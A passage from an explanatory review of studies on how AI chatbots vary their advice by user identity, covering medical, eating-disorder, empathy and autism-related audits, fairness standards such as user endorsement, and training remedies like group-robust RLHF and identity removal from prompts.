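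A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over the edits, the changes in accuracy were:

| | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

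The researchers chose these cases because the physicians' verdict on them was stable, so the physicians' figure could hardly have been much different. The models' losses are more informative because they show that advice changed after edits that did not change the physicians' majority view. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that models changed treatment advice more than clinicians did when only gender or style changed.

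Most of the models in the 2026 study recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The 2025 study emphasised the opposite error, recommending too little care, but it counted only changes towards less care as errors and tested different models. An anxious or emotional message can apparently lead some models to recommend more care and others to recommend less.

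The 2025 study's main experiment comes close to testing patients as users, because its questions read as if patients had sent them. Only about a fifth of the scenarios in the 2026 study came from the same two collections of questions. Most of the rest were exam cases, which are closer to what a clinician might type.

### When a clinician asks about a patient

Much larger tests have had models advise clinicians. In one, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and others gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models were more likely to recommend scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients, and more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients.

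The largest reported differences concerned mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. The ratio alone doesn't show how many patients the bias would affect, since it could mean 6% instead of 1% or 60% instead of 10%. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the differences between groups did not match what doctors would recommend. Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only occasionally, while UCSF says the recommendations often changed.

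A later test in gastroenterology found smaller differences. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models gave 136,000 answers about patients with bowel complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control group, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If a control patient had a 20% chance of this recommendation, a homeless Black patient would have a 29% chance.

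These results show excess alarm about mental health and too little investigation of physical illness in poorer patients. The first error can lead to the second if a doctor attributes a physical symptom to the patient's state of mind. But a clinician who writes "homeless" in a case summary may seem to be flagging it as medically relevant, while a patient might never mention it. The effects may therefore differ for patients who ask for themselves. They did differ when Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before medical questions, which produced small shifts.

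### Length and reading level

In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups into 84 patient profiles, and had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answer 500 medical questions from each. A model wrote the questions without access to the profiles, but each profile had its own set of questions, so this was not a strict counterfactual audit.

The researchers scored the 42,000 answers with two standard formulas:

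reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A higher reading ease means easier text, and the grade level is meant to represent years of schooling. The averages were:

| | Men | Women | Intersex people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease | 5.9 | 4.8 | −3.5 |
| Grade level | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.6 |

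Answers to American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander users were consistently the hardest to read, while answers to white and Asian users were among the easiest. Answers about mental health were especially hard to read.

All these scores are implausible for a chatbot, because a reading ease score below 30 counts as very difficult. Solving the two formulas together gives an average sentence length of about 41 words for men and 44 for intersex people. The software probably treated some bulleted lists as single long sentences, so part of the gap may come from layout. But about two-thirds of the gap in reading ease between men and intersex people comes from longer words, which layout can't explain.

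Differences in urgency were statistically significant but negligible. The largest gap between ethnic groups in the medical emergency score was 0.0041, between white users and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander users.

Harder text makes advice worse if the reader can't tell what to do and the added complexity provides nothing useful. An intersex user may need to know how a medicine interacts with hormone treatment, and explaining this takes longer words. If the model adds irrelevant material about hormones to an answer about a skin rash, the same long words make the advice worse. Reading scores can't distinguish these cases. A better test would ask people from each group to read the answers and say what they would do next, then ask doctors whether that was right.

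### Eating disorders

Missed danger is a particular concern with eating disorders because many people who have one do not recognise it or do not want to reveal it. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. Many contained the community's jargon, a clue to the writer's condition.

Three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B, answered each question first without a biography and then with each of 16 short biographies placed before it. Each biography gave two of three traits: race (white, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body size (a low or high body mass index). About 70% of the biographies also mentioned an eating disorder.

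Claude graded the answers for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms. An answer got 2 points for each kind if the risk was low, 1 if it was medium and 0 if it was high. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum:

safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / (7 × 2).

An answer rated low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score 11/14, or 79%. With biographies, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. The models almost never refused outright.

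Biographies that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. The average gain across all biographies was only 6 to 8 points, so those that mentioned no disorder must have helped little, if at all. The models could evidently give safer answers, but often did not until the user mentioned a disorder. When the user did mention one, the models also became worse at challenging narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders.

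When the question was the same, the models gave safer answers to women than to men, and to white users than to Black or Asian users. These gaps were generally below 5 points, and results for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly. Body size mattered far more. Answers to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher with Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher with Qwen. A 15-point gap is equivalent to one of the seven harms changing from low to high risk in every answer.

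Some of the body-size gap may be justified. The low-weight biographies described someone already underweight who wanted to weigh less, which is an obvious and immediate danger. A wish to lose weight is less alarming in a larger person with no other warning signs, but these questions contained other warning signs, and a larger person can also have a serious eating disorder. Some posts stated the writer's weight or gender, which could contradict the biography.

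The grading is another source of uncertainty. One clinician checked 628 of Claude's ratings and agreed with 74% of them. When they disagreed, Claude usually rated the risk lower than the clinician did. The clinician only checked ratings of answers to questions without a biography, so the check can't show whether Claude graded answers to different groups by the same standard. Claude saw the biographies when grading the other answers and had instructions to be stricter when a user seemed vulnerable. If it considered underweight users more vulnerable, it may have marked their answers more harshly, in which case the true body-size gap would be larger than reported.

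### How one assumption causes both errors

A model can miss danger in one group and exaggerate it in another by applying the same rule to both. Suppose a message is nine times as likely to come from someone with an eating disorder as from someone without one. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading the message = odds before × 9.

If a model assumes that 10% of thin white women and 2% of larger men have a disorder, the message raises these figures to

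(0.10/0.90) × 9 = 1.00, or 50%, and (0.02/0.98) × 9 ≈ 0.18, or about 16%.

If the model gives a warning only when the probability exceeds 30%, it will warn every thin white woman who sends this message, half of them unnecessarily. It will warn none of the larger men, although about one in six of them is ill.

The assumed rates may be too low for groups that doctors rarely diagnose, in which case the model will miss even more people. But the example shows that the model can miss people even when the rates are accurate. Most of the harm comes from the high threshold. A tactful question about how someone is eating does very little harm to a healthy user, so it makes sense to ask at 16% as well as at 50%. A compulsory referral or a refusal to help is more harmful and requires stronger evidence. The same reasoning applies to mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. Even if distress is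 more common in a group, membership alone is a poor reason to assess someone who came in with an unrelated complaint.

### Understanding other people's emotions

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a quarrel needs it to understand how the other person feels. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a profile of the user in the chatbot's memory interferes with that understanding. The researchers gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is.

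The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. One advantaged user held a prestigious history professorship and had inherited wealth. His disadvantaged counterpart was a Black woman who taught at three community colleges and sold blood plasma to pay for research materials. Human reviewers helped remove nine of the 42 questions because the answer might reasonably depend on the person. The percentages of correct answers for some of the models were:

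| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 80 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 76 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85 | 65 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 59 | 66 |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. Qwen2.5 was 6.9 points more accurate for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant gap. For several models, including Llama 3.2, adding any user profile lowered accuracy much more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged.

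A gap of 5 points on 33 questions amounts to fewer than two questions, so the results depend heavily on which questions the test includes. With all 42 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 4.8 points instead of 1.3, and Qwen2.5's reversed gap shrank to 0.6 points. The profiles also differed in many ways at once. When Fang and colleagues varied income, education or disability separately in three models, they found no significant effects.

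In another part of the study, closer to real advice, users described a problem in the first person, such as anxiety about a presentation, and the model chose among four reactions that experts had ranked. These users' profiles varied only in age, gender, religion and race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse reactions for women than for men, with a difference of 0.102 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.117). The paper describes the outcome both as right or wrong and as a score from 1 to 4, so the difference could be either 10 percentage points or a tenth of a point. It fell to 0.036 when the model reasoned before answering. Other models showed smaller gaps or chose better reactions for women, and no group got worse reactions from every model.

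### Empathy and explanations of distress

People in distress may also need to feel that someone understands them. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tested how a 2023 version of GPT-4 replied to posts from Reddit's mental health forums. In a sample of 50 posts, two clinical psychologists rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic overall than those from other Reddit users. But GPT-4's replies to Black and Asian posters scored lower on an automatic measure of empathy than its replies to white posters or those of unknown race. The gap was 5% to 17% for Asian posters and 2% to 13% for Black posters according to the paper's abstract, though the introduction gives 2% to 15% for Black posters.

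These percentages do not show that GPT-4 treated the same request differently. The researchers did not know the posters' race and had GPT-4 guess it from the posts, which also differed in content. When they took 11 neutral posts and changed only the stated or implied identity, empathy varied slightly and with no clear pattern by race. With an explicit identity, the average scores were:

| | Women | Men |
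|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The original posts, with no identity, averaged 0.53. Much of the gap in real posts could therefore be demand-side, although 11 posts are too few to rule out a supply-side gap.

Newer studies disagree about how much identity matters. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave four model families the same emotional experiences while changing the user's age, gender and culture, and reports that empathy varied substantially. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) tested six models and found that users who disclosed a marginalised identity were no less likely to get an engaged reply, recognition of suicide risk or details of crisis services. The share of replies flagged as risky differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between marginalised and majority users. The researchers suggest that gaps in these measures may have shrunk as models and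 their safety training improved. However, the two studies used different models and measures, so they can't establish a trend.

However, *CompAIssionate Other* also found that disclosing a marginalised identity changed how the models explained the user's distress. A reply can be warm and include a crisis line, yet attribute the distress to a problem the user never raised. For example, a man might write that he hasn't been able to sleep since losing his job, and mention that he is gay. If the reply focuses on the strain of being gay, he gets less help with losing his job, and a score for empathy or safety may not reflect this.

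## When tailored advice becomes stereotyping

A gay man who asks for help because he can't sleep after losing his job may or may not want the reply to take his sexuality into account. An adviser can fail him by ignoring it or by giving it too much weight.

### Traits that should and shouldn't matter

Some traits change the correct answer. A person with kidney disease may need a smaller dose of a common drug. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US employment law. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A user's goal can also make a trait relevant. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) mentions a wheelchair user who asks for date ideas at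 accessible places.

By contrast, using a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, doesn't affect how much mathematics someone can follow. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 500 technical questions, with and without first sending one of 26 messages that revealed a disability. In one example, a user asked about screen-reader settings and then asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price options. The model left out every equation, compared options to insurance and offered to go into more detail. Without the screen-reader question, it gave the full derivation. A blind user still needs the equations, in a format the software can read.

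Raters with relevant backgrounds preferred the answer written without the disclosure in 82.4% of comparisons. The researchers' automatic index of lost content is weaker evidence because it counts losses but not gains, so random variation between two answers also registers as a loss. Reading level can move in either direction, so its average drop of 0.9 of a school grade suggests real but modest simplification.

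### The autism audit

It is harder to tell whether a trait is relevant in social advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the problem, collected 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative and uninterested in romance. The researchers wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each stereotype. The introversion dilemma was about a tired user whose colleagues have invited them for drinks. Six models then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype.

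The same six models had to choose an option for every variation, ten times in each of four conditions, which produced 345,000 responses. Depending on the condition, the user gave no self-description, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotyped trait ("I have poor social skills") or claimed its opposite ("I have good social skills"). The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models have since replaced all six.

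The last two conditions show whether a dilemma really depends on the stereotype. Claiming the trait instead of its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Saying "I am autistic" changed it in 36. The clearest shifts were towards caution. Pooled over the six models, the shares of responses that recommended the cautious option were:

| Cautious option | No self-description | Autistic | Stereotyped trait | Largest shift in one model, with autism stated |
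|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% | Claude, 16% to 74% |
| Stick with a favourite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% | 69% | Llama, 24% to 79% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 54% | Llama, 49% to 69% |
| Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | 44% | Claude, 35% to 48% |

Five of the six models told users to decline invitations more often when the users said they were autistic than when they said they were introverted. The figures for Llama were 84% and 50%. This difference suggests that the five models did not simply take autistic users to be introverted. Gemini treated the two groups alike.

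The shift away from confrontation doesn't fit the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous either. Llama and DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to users who called themselves dangerous than to those who called themselves calm, yet they recommended it less often to autistic users. A general tendency to protect autistic users from stress would explain this better. Wohn and colleagues also conclude that stereotypes account for only part of the effect.

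Some of the advice to autistic users was bolder. GPT-4o mini told 82% of them to push for an unusual idea in a group project, compared with 70% of users who didn't describe themselves. Autism made little difference in dilemmas about honesty, intelligence or criticising a colleague.

Forcing models to choose probably exaggerates how much ordinary advice would change, since a chatbot could otherwise suggest going for half an hour. The study also didn't include a neutral self-description, such as being left-handed. As with other stated identities, a model may respond to a mention of autism as if it were a request to tailor the answer.

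### What autistic adults thought of it

Wohn and colleagues then showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults in the United States. Each person saw three charts of how often the models chose each option, and three pairs of full answers written with and without a mention of autism.

The 11 participants disagreed about the same advice. When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and warned that such advice could do real damage, while another thought it made some sense. One welcomed the caution because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another objected that it kept people safe without helping them to be themselves. Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. Several liked that the answers to autistic users were more concrete and step-by-step, though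 a cold tone prompted the remark about Spock in the paper's title. Only one of the 11 said they would not tell a chatbot about their autism.

Eleven people can't show how common each view is, but their disagreement is a problem for any score that leaves out the recipients. Suppose half the recipients rate a change in advice +1 and half rate it −1. The average is zero, the same as for a change that nobody noticed. A grader who has to give the advice a single mark has the same problem.

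Language models seem especially unreliable at judging whether advice stereotypes a user. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) had two AI judges score 576 answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to users with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was about 0.8 for whether an answer encouraged masking (hiding one's traits to seem normal), but −0.03 for stereotyping and −0.70 for infantilization.

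Asking recipients whether tailored advice is acceptable doesn't fully settle the question, because their opinions depend on what they see. One participant assumed from a chart that the model's reasoning was condescending, but became less critical after reading its explanation, which was about the user's comfort. A plausible explanation can make a stereotype more acceptable without improving the advice. People may also like bad advice. In an earlier study that Wohn and colleagues cite, autistic participants preferred a chatbot's advice on workplace communication to a person's, but practitioners thought the chatbot's advice could be misleading or harmful.

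### Three standards for one invitation

The invitation to drinks can also be used to compare three standards for fair advice. Suppose that declining is the better choice for 60% of the autistic users who ask and for 35% of other users. These figures are invented. Suppose too that one question about what the user wants from the evening would reveal the better choice 85% of the time. The shares of users who get the right advice are then:

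| Standard | Autistic users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone ("go") | 40% | 65% |
| Follow the group average | 60% | 65% |
| Ask about the user's goals, then advise | 85% | 85% |

The best argument for giving everyone the same answer is that the rule is easy to check. A counterfactual audit will expose any breach, and nobody has to trust a developer to decide which differences are fair. Users also lose nothing by being open about themselves. In this example the rule fails most autistic users, but its defenders can point out that a shared answer can allow for different needs. A chatbot could tell everyone to go for half an hour if they want to know their colleagues better and to rest if they don't. That works for an evening out, but an answer that covered every condition affecting a drug dose would be too long to use.

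A chatbot that ignores traits can also keep people from using their rights. An applicant who hears that a ban on headwear applies equally to everyone may never ask for a religious exemption. Most fairness tests would not detect this error. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, both nearly perfect on two older fairness tests, rarely scored above 75%. Instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognising real differences. After such instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

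Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether the difference between groups mattered before answering. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But the count covers only questions where treating groups differently was warranted, so a method that made models differentiate too readily could also do well. Some of the "correct" answers are also political judgements, such as those about whether to make a special effort to recruit more Black university teachers.

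When nothing else is known about a user, following the group average is defensible because it is the best available guess. In the example, it helps autistic users without making things worse for anyone else. There is some evidence for this limited benefit. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), adding a demographic profile made answers fit users' values better on average in five of seven models, but only by making answers to members of the same group more alike. Real conversation history partly offset this effect and helped most where the stereotyping was worst.

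The remaining mistakes all involve telling people to stay at home when they would have been glad they went. The 40% of autistic users in this group will get the same advice after the next invitation. This is also harder to excuse in a chatbot than in an insurer processing a form, because a chatbot can ask the user.

Equal quality, judged by each person's own goals, works best in the example because the question provides information that the label lacks. But users have to answer an extra question, and some won't know what they want. This standard is also the hardest to audit, because two different answers can both meet it, and an outsider can't tell whether they do without knowing the users' goals.

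### When the average records an injustice

The 60% might result from mistreatment. Perhaps autistic employees are better off at home because their colleagues mock them or always choose loud bars. If a chatbot advises them to stay home, they become more isolated at work, and next year the average will support the same advice more strongly.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this kind of effect compounding injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she defines it as taking an injustice, or its immediate consequences, as a reason for an action that extends the harm. One of her examples is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because abuse victims are more likely to die. The price accurately reflects her risk, but the abuse now costs her money as well. Another of her examples, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future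 harm*, is a lender that refuses a woman a loan because of her low income, which results from unequal pay.

Better data can't always solve this problem. If biased managers have underrated women, correcting their reviews makes the data fairer and more accurate. But if employers have paid women less, the lower average is correct, and Hellman argues that improving accuracy doesn't address the unfairness. A chatbot that bases a woman's salary request on what women earn would repeat that underpayment in her next contract.

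Hellman treats this consideration as one reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. Her examples are also about institutions that make decisions about people, whereas an adviser is supposed to be on the user's side. Hiding that some colleagues are hostile, or that some employers punish women who negotiate, would leave the user less prepared. The adviser can mention the obstacle without advising the user to avoid the situation. For the invitation, the adviser could warn that the bar may be loud and suggest a quieter one.

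### Would the user endorse the change?

A usable test that follows from these arguments is whether the user would endorse the change in the answer if they knew the trait had caused it. Like equal treatment, this test compares the answers with and without the trait, but it lets the user judge the difference because their goals are at stake. The advice can rely on group averages only if the user would accept them as evidence about their own case.

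The kidney patient would endorse the smaller dose, and the applicant with a hijab would want to know about the exemption. A blind student who asked for a derivation would not want the equations left out. Few women would accept a lower salary figure if the chatbot told them it chose the figure because women usually earn less. Autistic users would disagree about the invitation, so knowing that a user is autistic isn't enough to justify either answer, and the chatbot should ask the user or offer both.

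Disabled people already draw similar distinctions. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, who mostly told chatbots what they needed for a task instead of naming their disability. They saved diagnoses for medical questions or for times when they expected the label to be useful. They objected when a chatbot's memory brought their disability into unrelated conversations, a use they had not agreed to, and they wanted control over where the information was used.

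Telling a model what kind of advice you need may also work better than naming your condition. In Gupta and Buryi's test, a profile of the user's condition and preferences barely changed how far the models encouraged masking. On a scale from 0 to 4, Claude's score went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. When the researchers added explicit instructions, including one not to recommend masking, Claude's score fell to 0.31 and GPT-5's to 0.50.

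*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) applies a stricter rule, that tailoring is appropriate only if the user explicitly asks for it. This makes sense for the speech models the paper tests, because people can't easily hide their age or gender when they talk. But the rule is too strict for written advice. Someone who mentions kidney disease when asking about a painkiller would want a warning even if she didn't know to request one.

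An auditor could apply the endorsement test by recruiting people who have the trait and showing them both answers without labels. After they choose, the auditor would reveal which answer was tailored to the trait and ask them to choose again. The auditor should report the share who endorse the tailored answer, since an average rating would hide a split. If a large minority rejects it, the chatbot should offer it as an option.

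People can endorse advice that harms them. Mentioning an eating disorder makes a chatbot's answers safer, but a user who is ill may resent the warnings that protect them. A better test in such cases is whether the user would endorse the advice after recovering, although someone else has to guess the answer. People can also get used to unfair treatment. A woman underpaid for years may think a low salary figure is reasonable, so she needs to see the figure a man would have got before anyone asks whether she agrees with hers.

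## Technical remedies and what they cost

A woman can notice a gap by comparing the salary figure a model gives her with the one it gives a man, but this leaves the work to her. A better remedy would be a model that gives both the same sound figure. Developers can work towards this during training, or later by controlling what the model receives and how it answers. Users can also do a few things themselves. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some can make advice more equal without making it better.

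### Broader data and more representative raters

A model trained on little African American English (AAE) could learn from more of it. Dropping the banned-word list that reduced the amount of AAE in C4 would take little work, but it would let some inappropriate text back in. A developer who wanted everyday speech, which is scarce online, would probably have to pay speakers for it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reviews earlier attempts and reports that extra dialect data can also lower accuracy in standard English.

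In a small test in the same paper, the researchers gave six open models a little further training on tweets in AAE and their translations into standard English. Each model then chose between an AAE ending and a standard English ending for the start of a new AAE tweet. The models chose the AAE ending 6 to 12 percentage points more often than before the training. A modest amount of data can evidently change a model's preferred style, but the test did not measure advice.

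Developers can also change who rates the answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies. From the people who had rated answers for PRISM, a lottery picked 145 whose age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, marital status and employment matched those of US adults. In one version, only this panel's choices counted. In another, every rater's choices counted, in proportion to the rater's chance π of being picked:

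loss = Σᵢ πᵢLᵢ / Σᵢ πᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's choices. Averaging within each rater stops people who rated many answers from having more say than others.

The researchers trained small Llama models in both ways and tested them against 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had drawn up. Models trained on the panel's choices followed the principles best, and weighting also beat ordinary training. The test measured values, not the quality of advice. The remedy is also limited because a representative panel gives a group with 1% of the population 1% of the say, which is one or two people in a panel of 145. The quotas apply to one trait at a time, so a panel with the right number of women and the right number of Black people could still have too few Black women.

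A cheaper step is to check the reward model before using it. A developer could take prompts written in both AAE and standard English, have the model rank the same two standard English answers to each version, and count how often the ranking changes. The main expense would be paying AAE speakers to write natural prompts, which is small compared with the cost of training a chatbot.

### Training for the worst-off group

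Better data still leaves the problem that averaging favours the majority. Instead of the lowest average loss, group-robust training looks for

min over models of max over groups g of E_g[loss],

where E_g[loss] is the average loss on group g's data. In practice, the training program measures each group's loss, gives more weight to the group with the highest, updates the model and repeats.

Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and a developer can choose between three models. The scores measure the quality of their advice out of 100:

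| | Majority | Minority | Average | Lowest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 86 | 82 | 85.6 | 82 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 0 |

A developer who maximises the average will choose Model 1, and one who maximises the lowest group's score will choose Model 2. One who only minimises the gap will choose Model 3, although everyone would get better advice from Model 1 or Model 2. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the main reason not to use the gap as the only target in training or in an audit.

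Among 100 users, switching from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers scores by 4 points each for 90 people and raises them by 12 points each for the other 10, a total loss of 360 points against a gain of 120. On points alone, Model 2 is better only if a point for the minority counts more than three times as much as a point for the majority. But some points may matter more than others. If advice that scores below 80 is unsafe to follow, Model 1 is unsafe for one user in ten, while Model 2 is safe for everyone.

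Maximising the lowest score can also lower many people's scores for a small gain to a few. A fourth model that scored 83 for both groups would beat Model 2 by this rule, although 90 people would each lose 3 points and only 10 would each gain 1. Some groups' requests are also harder to answer. If no model can score above 70 for people with a very rare disease, training will keep sacrificing other groups' scores for tiny gains in theirs.

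### Evidence for group-robust methods

Small groups are the hardest to help, because there is little data about what they want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examined an earlier method that trains one reward model per group and then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of the worst-off group. The method worked poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data. A reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons it is trained on, so a model trained on 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one trained on all of it.

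Mukherjee and colleagues therefore gave the groups' reward models a shared part, which learns from everyone's choices, and a small part specific to each group. In a test with film reviews, where the minority supplied 1% of the data, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when training used the groups' true preferences. In a test with maths problems, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but did worse than separate reward models at 15% and 20%. The groups were simulated with formulas, such as one that rewarded short answers, and the models were tiny by current standards.

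Separate reward models can help even without a rule about the worst-off group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Replacing a single reward model with separate ones raised accuracy at predicting the raters' choices from 56% to 64% for the group the single model had served best, and from 40% to 73% for the group it had served worst. Accuracy rose for every group, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But the single reward model was easy to beat, because it was right only 47% of the time and guessing between two answers would give 50%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either version.

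*MixDPO* (2026) used choices made by real people, and its method accounts for some preferences being stronger than others. It preserved the preferences of demographic subgroups better than standard training did in two datasets, usually with no loss in overall performance. However, the models were small, and a model that matches a group's preferences may still give that group incorrect advice.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limited the gap directly. In one version of their method, the reward model must be about equally likely to rank two answers correctly for every group. A model that was equally bad for everyone would satisfy this rule, so they combined it with the ordinary loss:

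total = loss + λ × (amount by which the gap exceeds the limit).

The weight λ adjusts during training. In a test on US census data about employment, the method cut the gap between groups in the predicted rate from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also report less bias in several language models without a loss of quality. But their theory includes a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so a strict enough limit can lower quality.

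Part of the trade-off comes from giving everyone the same answer. If half of users want one answer to a question and half want the opposite, no single answer can satisfy more than half of them, but a model that can tell the two halves apart can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, built a training method on this idea. They judge it by each group's distortion:

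distortion = W* / W,

where W is the group's average satisfaction and W* is the highest it could get from any fixed mix of answers. A distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would with the best fixed mix. Because each group has its own W*, a group whose members can never be very satisfied doesn't drag down the rest.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee for every group on a list the developer draws up in advance, and the groups can overlap, as women and people over 60 do. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group got about 93% of the satisfaction available from a fixed mix (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% (1.28) under a standard method that treats everyone alike.

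The data this method needs is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so it takes about ten times as many comparisons in total when that group is 1% of users as when it is 10%. The model must also know which groups a user belongs to when it answers, so a developer would have to ask for sensitive traits or guess them. A wrong guess would bring back the stereotyping the method is supposed to prevent. The guarantee covers only satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with false answers.

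### Removing irrelevant identity before the model answers

Retraining is out of reach for anyone who uses another company's model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, developed a method that leaves the model unchanged and edits the request instead. It has three stages:

1. A small program finds statements of identity in the request, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
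2. A language model rewrites the request without the irrelevant statements, and the chatbot answers the rewritten version.
3. If the developer wants a personal touch, the chatbot adapts the style of the answer to the user. A check then compares the meaning of the two versions, and the user gets the neutral answer if they differ.

The idea came from a test of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers asked the model the questions as 18 users, each of whom stated one trait: one of three levels of education, four religions, three races, two employment situations, three ages or three genders. Accuracy varied by up to 3.8% between users. But probes of the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones 86% to 87% of the time, whichever trait the user stated. This suggests that the user's identity affects which answer the model gives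 but not what it knows. The evidence is indirect, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers.

The researchers then tested the first two stages on Llama 3.3 and two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean of all 18:

bias = Σᵢ |sᵢ − s̄| / 18.

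They also tried a simple instruction not to assume or use the user's identity. Averaged over the three models, the bias, apparently in percentage points, was:

| Test | No remedy | Instruction | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Hard general knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

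Most of these gaps were small before the rewriting. The largest, 4.5 points for gpt-oss on general knowledge, accounts for most of the average in that row. The reduction is also nearly automatic, because once the rewriting removes the identity, all 18 users ask the same question, and their answers can differ only by chance or because the rewriting failed.

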